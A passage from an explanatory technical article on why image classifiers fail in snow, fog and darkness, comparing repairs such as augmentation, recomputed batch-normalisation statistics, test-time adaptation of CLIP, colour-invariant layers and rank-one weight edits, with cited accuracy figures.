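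On ACDC, subtraction often failed to identify night because the most similar easy clusters also contained night photographs, which removed the difference. Taking the best-matching sentences without subtraction did identify it. With either method, the software can only report problems described by a sentence on its list. Csurka and colleagues had a language model write a longer list for WildDash 2. This added phrases such as "miraculous midnight" but didn't make the descriptions noticeably more accurate.

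### Grouping errors in photographs of dogs

In September 2026, Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested whether their method of grouping photographs could find problems they had introduced deliberately. They trained a recent classifier, YOLO26, to distinguish 93 dog breeds, and it labelled 90% of 887 test photographs correctly. They then altered every test photograph with motion blur, drawn snow, drawn rain, a black area over part of the picture, or black bars, choosing both the type of alteration and its strength (from 20% to 80%) at random. Accuracy fell to 38%.

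That figure mixes all five alterations and four strengths, so it can't show how much the snow contributed. The researchers wanted to know whether the software would detect the alterations without information about them. It sorted the photographs into three clusters: one for snow and rain, one almost entirely for bars, and one for blur and blacked-out areas. Strength didn't affect the sorting, so even mild snow went into the right cluster. A language model described the clusters with roughly accurate terms such as "noise-overlay", "vertical occlusion" and "blur", but it also called the third cluster "indoor", although many of its photographs weren't taken indoors.

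Among the unaltered photographs, the software found a cluster of 35 that mostly showed dogs in snow. The classifier got 94% of them right, slightly more than its average. The sample is small, but there is no sign here that real snow on the ground made a breed harder to recognise. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster of 14 photographs with cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur. More than half of the photographs did not fit into any cluster, so the software would have missed a weakness among those.

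The software also failed to report the poor picture quality in the worst of the videos from Ukraine, although a person would probably have noticed it first. It put nearly all of that video's pictures into one cluster, where accuracy was only 44%, but described them by their silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting.

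## Methods that reduce these failures

A developer who knows that a classifier fails in snow, fog or darkness can change its training pictures, the way it rescales its internal values, its first layer, or a few of its weights. The methods differ a lot in what they need:

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| augmentation | training pictures | a new training run |
| learned weather model | training pictures | unlabelled pictures of the condition, a new training run |
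| larger pretraining | training pictures | up to billions of photographs |
| new normalisation statistics | stored averages | some unlabelled pictures in the same condition |
| test-time adaptation of CLIP | weights, prompts or final scores | unlabelled test pictures as they arrive |
| colour-invariant layer | the first layer | a new training run |
| weight edit | one later layer | one edited picture |

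Researchers have measured most of the gains on objects and traffic signs, not on scenes.

### Augmentation and its side effects

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the photographs with their original labels. A common form is colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour. In the CODaN experiment, changes of this kind raised ResNet-18's night accuracy from 36.0% to 48.3% with no night photographs in the training data.

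AugMix is more elaborate. It sends copies of a photograph $x$ through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotating and shearing, and blends the results with the original:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,T_i(x)$$

Here $T_i$ is one chain, the random weights $w_i$ add up to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training also penalises the network for assigning different label probabilities to the original and the blended copies. None of the chains adds snow or fog. In a comparison by Laugros and colleagues, AugMix helped less with the group that includes weather than with noise and blur.

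*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites evidence that augmenting training images with Gaussian noise makes a model better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast. A likely reason is that noise hides fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces.

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, looked for such side effects in ordinary photographs. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class, and marked which of 16 properties set it apart. The properties include darker lighting, colour, background and pose, but not weather. For each property the researchers calculated

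$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with the property}}{1-\text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

They then retrained ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of colour jitter. The error ratio fell for dark pictures and for pictures with unusual colours, but rose for pictures with unusual poses. Judging by the charts' scales, the ratio for dark pictures fell by up to about 0.4, while the ratio for poses rose by about 0.04, to roughly 0.82, which means the network still made fewer errors on unusual poses than on the average picture. Part of the rise may be due to fewer errors on dark pictures, which lower the average error rate used as the ratio's denominator. But unusual poses are far more common in ImageNet than dark pictures, so a small loss on poses can affect many photographs.

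Random cropping helped the network classify objects that are only partly in view but made it more sensitive to unusual backgrounds. This side effect may matter more in winter, because snow on the ground is an unusual background for most objects.

### Training on learned snow

Augmentation can also imitate the weather itself. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained a network $G$ to turn a picture with little snow into one with more. It learns from two piles of unlabelled pictures, one for each amount of snow, and doesn't need the same view in both. A short list of numbers, $\delta$, controls how the added snow looks. The classifier's weights $w$ should then make the loss $\ell$ small even for the most harmful snow that $G$ can produce:

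$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

The software adds random snow to a batch of pictures ten times, keeps the version with the highest total loss, and trains the classifier on that version and the clear originals.

They tested the method on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign pictures with snow, haze and rain at levels from 0 to 5. The network $G$ learned from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier used labels only for level 0. The two classifiers it was compared with had labels for both levels. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in per cent at levels that none of the methods had trained on.

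| Condition and level | Ordinary training | Training against adversarial noise | Training on learned weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow, 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| snow, 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| snow, 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| haze, 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| rain, 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

The method gained about 10 points over ordinary training in the heaviest snow, compared with 1.5 points at level 3. This is useful because blizzards are much harder to photograph than light snow. However, the snow in CURE-TSR is an added effect and the pictures are cropped to the sign, so the test gives little evidence about white roads or fields.

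Robey and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet-C. They trained $G$ on ten ImageNet classes and used it to train a ResNet-50 on 50 others. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% in snow, from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog and from 16.3% to 36.0% in frost. But they trained $G$ on the same corruption they tested, so these gains don't measure how the classifier handles unfamiliar weather.

The comparison with AugMix is partly unusable because AugMix scored 1.1% in snow, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Something probably went wrong in that training run, since AugMix usually improves on ordinary training. Its better result in fog (29.1%) and worse result in frost (29.5%) are plausible.

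The method can combine conditions by applying one network after another. This raised accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8% on pictures that were both brighter and foggy. Combining snow and dusk in a similar way would be worth trying on street scenes.

Labels are the main difficulty in training a scene classifier on photographs with added snow. If a photograph of a mountain keeps the label "mountain" after software adds snow, training on it may make the classifier reject "mountain snowy" when that label is right. A developer would have to leave out categories whose correct label changes when snow is added, just as a tester would.

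### More photographs

Pretraining on a much larger image collection reduces errors under many conditions at once. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNeXt-101 networks. The one trained only on ImageNet had a mean corruption error of 66.6, and the one pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had 51.7. A larger version with the same pretraining had 45.7.

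Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models trained on more data were more accurate across the 16 properties they studied, but methods designed to improve robustness brought no significant gain. Taori and colleagues had earlier found much the same on other natural photographs. In CNS-Bench, pretraining on a larger labelled collection also reduced the relative error.

Like CLIP, the network pretrained on Instagram images may simply have had more fog and snow in its training data. The gain may also vary by type of corruption, since pretraining on a larger labelled dataset helped ResNet-50 about twice as much with Gaussian noise as with snow.

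### New statistics for batch normalisation

Networks such as ResNet-50 rescale their internal values at many points. For each filter, a batch normalisation layer takes the output $z$ and computes

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the average output of that filter, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. During training, the layer calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards it uses stored values that describe the training set, which for ImageNet means mostly well-lit photographs.

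Suppose a filter that responds to window frames has a stored average output of 10 and a stored standard deviation of 4 (the figures are invented). A window in clear air gives an output of 18, which becomes $(18-10)/4 = +2$ with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. Thick fog lowers the average output to 5 and the standard deviation to 1, and the same window now gives 7. With the stored statistics this becomes $(7-10)/4=-0.75$, and the next step in most networks turns negative values into zero, so the evidence for the window is lost. With statistics from foggy pictures, the result is $(7-5)/1=+2$ again. Darkness also shrinks both the average and the spread of many outputs, although noise adds some spread back.

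Schneider and colleagues therefore replaced the stored statistics with ones from the corrupted test pictures. This needs no labels and no retraining. When only $n$ pictures are available, the new statistics are unreliable, so the researchers mixed them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and did the same for the variance. The number $N$ sets how much weight the stored values get. With $N=16$ and eight pictures, the new average counts for a third.

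The table shows the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for four versions of ResNet-50. Lower is better.

| Training | Stored statistics | New statistics, 8 pictures | New statistics, thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 with recomputed batch-normalization statistics has a lower error than an AugMix network with its original statistics, and the two methods work well together. Recomputing the statistics from just one image lowered the ordinary network's error from 76.7 to 71.4. These scores average all 15 corruptions, so they don't show how much of the gain applies to snow or fog.

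Retraining ResNet-50 networks with either of two alternatives to batch normalisation helped less. These networks scored about 72, so batch normalisation is not the underlying cause of the errors. The researchers argue that the corrupted pictures still contain the useful information, but wrong scaling hides it.

The method requires the test pictures to share a condition. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A website that receives sunny, foggy and dark photographs in random order would see a similarly small improvement. The method also didn't help the networks pretrained on Instagram images, and it made the largest one slightly worse.

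Outdoor cameras meet the requirement better, since fog usually lasts for hours, but they raise two other problems. First, the repair applies one average and one spread to each filter. This is almost ideal for ImageNet-C's fog, which lowers contrast equally across the picture, but the effect of real fog depends on distance, so no single correction suits the whole picture. Second, a fixed camera may show the same street in every picture, whereas a batch in ImageNet-C shows hundreds of kinds of object. The new averages would then describe the street as well as the fog, and subtracting them could remove some of the evidence for "street". Giving more weight to the stored statistics would limit this damage.

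### Adapting CLIP while it runs

The versions of CLIP in most recent tests are vision transformers, which rescale each picture using its own statistics. They have no stored averages to replace, so researchers adjust other things as the unlabelled test pictures arrive. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods using the same software. Four of them illustrate the range:

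- TPT makes 63 altered copies of a picture and adjusts the text prompt until the model is more confident about the clearest copies.
- BATCLIP adjusts the weights of the normalisation layers, using a batch of pictures.
- ECALP stores earlier test pictures and passes labels between similar ones.
- OnZeta estimates how often each class occurs in the test pictures and corrects the scores accordingly.

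The table gives accuracy in per cent. The weather columns use ImageNet-C at severity 5. The last column uses ordinary photographs of 397 scene categories from the SUN database.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | Snow | Frost | Fog | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 66.7 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 62.6 |
| TPT | 68.9 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 38.7 | 65.5 |
| BATCLIP | 66.9 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 43.0 | 65.7 |
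| ECALP | 70.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 68.9 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 70.4 |

The heaviest simulated snow halves CLIP's accuracy, a loss of 34 points, and none of the four methods recovers more than 5 of them. Fog of the same severity lowers accuracy by 29 points, compared with the 2.4 points that Liu and colleagues measured with thinner fog.

ECALP has the best score in snow, but most of its gain is not specific to snow, since it adds 4.7 points in snow and 3.5 on clean pictures. OnZeta adds slightly more on clean pictures than in snow. BATCLIP adds 3.0 points in snow and 5.4 in fog but only 0.2 on clean pictures, so it comes closest to correcting the errors that the weather causes. Huang and colleagues conclude that adjusting normalisation layers works best for corruptions. Their strongest method of this type, DeYO, raised the average over all 15 corruptions from 25.5% to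 35.0%, although that average includes noise and blur as well as weather.

The scene results are encouraging, with gains of 3 to 8 points on unaltered photographs. The study didn't add snow or fog to these scenes, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold in bad weather.

Many of these methods train the model to be more confident. They lower the entropy of its answer,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

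where $p_c$ is the share of label $c$. Entropy is high when the shares are nearly equal and zero when one label has everything. This works if the leading label is usually right. For the invented snowy street, where "ski slope" led "street" by 0.51 to 0.34, lowering the entropy would push "ski slope" up further and make the error worse.

Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, found that after CLIP had adapted by lowering entropy, many of its wrong answers on ImageNet-C had confidences above 0.95. Its accuracy fell from 11.1% to 5.2% on images with Gaussian noise, but rose slightly on images with snow and fog.

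Their own method, CDIM, makes three changes. It averages CLIP's scores with scores based on DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. It still lowers the entropy of single answers, leaving out the least certain 5%, but it also rewards variety across the batch, so that the model doesn't give everything the same few labels. Finally, it lowers the scores of labels that the model has been giving too often. The results at severity 5 are the best of the two studies for weather:

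| Condition | CLIP, unchanged | BATCLIP | CDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 32.4 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
| frost | 29.9 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| fog | 35.9 | 40.2 | 45.6 |
| all 15 corruptions | 24.5 | 30.1 | 36.9 |

The change in the training goal contributed most. Adding it alone to a version that only lowers entropy raised average accuracy from 25.2% to 33.8%, while adding DINOv2 alone raised it to 28.7%. CDIM also helped when the researchers mixed all 15 corruptions, where accuracy with a larger CLIP rose from 39.6% to 46.9%.

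CDIM assumes that all classes are about equally common, which is true of ImageNet-C but not of an outdoor camera. The last step subtracts the logarithm of a label's average share, $\bar\pi_c$, from its score:

$$z_c^{\text{adj}} = z_c - \log\bar\pi_c$$

Suppose a camera repeatedly shows the invented daylight street, with scores of 3.0 for "street", 2.0 for "crosswalk" and 0.5 for "ski slope". The average shares settle at 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Subtracting their logarithms from the scores gives all three labels the same score, about 3.4, so "street" no longer leads. Anyone using such a method on a fixed camera would have to drop the subtraction or supply realistic class frequencies.

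Models that keep adapting as conditions change can lose accuracy. Kim and colleagues normally reset the model before each new corruption. Without resets, BATCLIP's average accuracy fell from 30.1% to 18.4%, below unchanged CLIP's, and CDIM's fell from 36.9% to 34.6%. In a test by Huang and colleagues, TPT's accuracy without resets dropped below 10% within about 2,000 pictures, because early errors altered the prompt and led to more errors. Weather changes without warning, so an outdoor system needs a rule for when to reset.

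### A first layer that ignores the strength of the light

A network can also discard information about the lighting before it learns anything. Lengyel and colleagues put a colour-invariant layer in front of ResNet-18. It replaces the colour photograph with a map of edges, each measured relative to the local brightness. Leaving out the terms for colour, the value at each pixel is

$$W = \frac{\sqrt{E_x^2+E_y^2}}{E}$$

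where $E$ is the brightness and $E_x$ and $E_y$ are its rates of change across and down the picture. Training also sets how much the layer smooths the picture before it measures the edges.

For example, a door might have brightness 0.2 and the wall around it 0.4. The difference is 0.2 and the average is 0.3, so the difference divided by the average is 0.67. With a tenth of the light, the values are 0.02 and 0.04 but the ratio is still 0.67, so a network that receives only the ratio gets the same input at both light levels.

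On CODaN, the layer raised the night accuracy of a network trained only on daytime photographs from 48.3% to about 60%, while daytime accuracy stayed at about 81%. This gain and the earlier one from changing brightness and colour during training add up to 24 points, without any night pictures. Night accuracy is still about 20 points below daytime accuracy. Dividing by a very small brightness also amplifies noise, and the layer can't remove the halos and reflections of street lamps.

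The same calculation shows why the layer should help much less in fog, which adds light as well as removing it. At 50 metres in the fog of the earlier example, the door and the wall have brightnesses of about 0.67 and 0.71, so the ratio falls from 0.67 to about 0.06. Snow on the ground changes the surface rather than the light, and a white road has different edges from a black one at any brightness.

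### Rewriting the response to snow

Santurkar and colleagues corrected errors on snowy roads by changing the weights of one layer in an ImageNet VGG network so that the network would process snowy roads like ordinary ones.

One experiment edited a network using a single photograph of a police van. A person marked the road and replaced it with a snow texture, and the researchers ran both versions through the network. At each position, the snowy version gives a list of numbers just before the last convolutional layer, called a key. The original version gives another list just after that layer, called a value. The edit changes the layer so that the snowy keys produce the original values, without using the label "police van".

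The change to the weights $W$ has a restricted form:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

The vector $d$ is the main direction of the snowy keys, and $C$ describes the keys that other pictures produce. For any new input, the layer adds the same correction $\Lambda$ in proportion to how strongly the input matches the single direction for snow, which makes the edit a rank-one update. Including $C$ minimizes the edit's effect on other inputs.

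A tiny layer with two numbers, one for road and one for snow, shows the effect. At first it passes both numbers on unchanged:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=W+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, an ordinary road, $(1,0)$, still gives $(1,0)$, and snow, $(0,1)$, now gives $(1,0)$ too, so the later layers respond to snow as if it were road.

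The researchers tested the edit on real Flickr photographs of seven classes on snowy roads, including school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters. They had about 20 photographs of each class, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit lowered the error rate across several classes, although the example had shown only a police van. They published the gains as a chart. With 20 photographs in a class, one corrected label lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the finding that errors fell is more reliable than the exact size of the drop.

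Fine-tuning (ordinary further training) on the same snowy picture and its label didn't reduce the errors, whether it updated the one layer alone or that layer and all later ones. Training can fit a single labelled picture just by raising the score for "police van", without changing how the network handles snow.

A larger test on repainted pictures supports the same conclusion. It covered ImageNet and Places365 networks and many kinds of change, such as making wheels look wooden. Editing the network with three example pictures from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning fixed errors in the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

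On the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow, the snow edit lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more errors. The drop was small, presumably because the network can still recognise skis and sleds by their shape.

The edit could do much more harm to a Places365 classifier, because snow is the main evidence for "snowfield" and strong evidence for "ski slope", and the edit would turn that evidence into evidence for a road. In the experiment by Bau and colleagues, switching off four units, including a snow detector, made a Places365 network miss many ski resorts. Santurkar and colleagues warn against the edit where snow is essential to a label.

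This harm could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy. In their larger test, the researchers accepted edits that lowered overall accuracy by up to 0.25 points. A single category makes up about 0.27% of the Places365 validation set, so an edit within that limit could cause the classifier to mislabel nearly every picture of "snowfield". A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for snowy streets and winter categories. For a camera that films only city streets, losing the ability to recognize "snowfield" may be acceptable.
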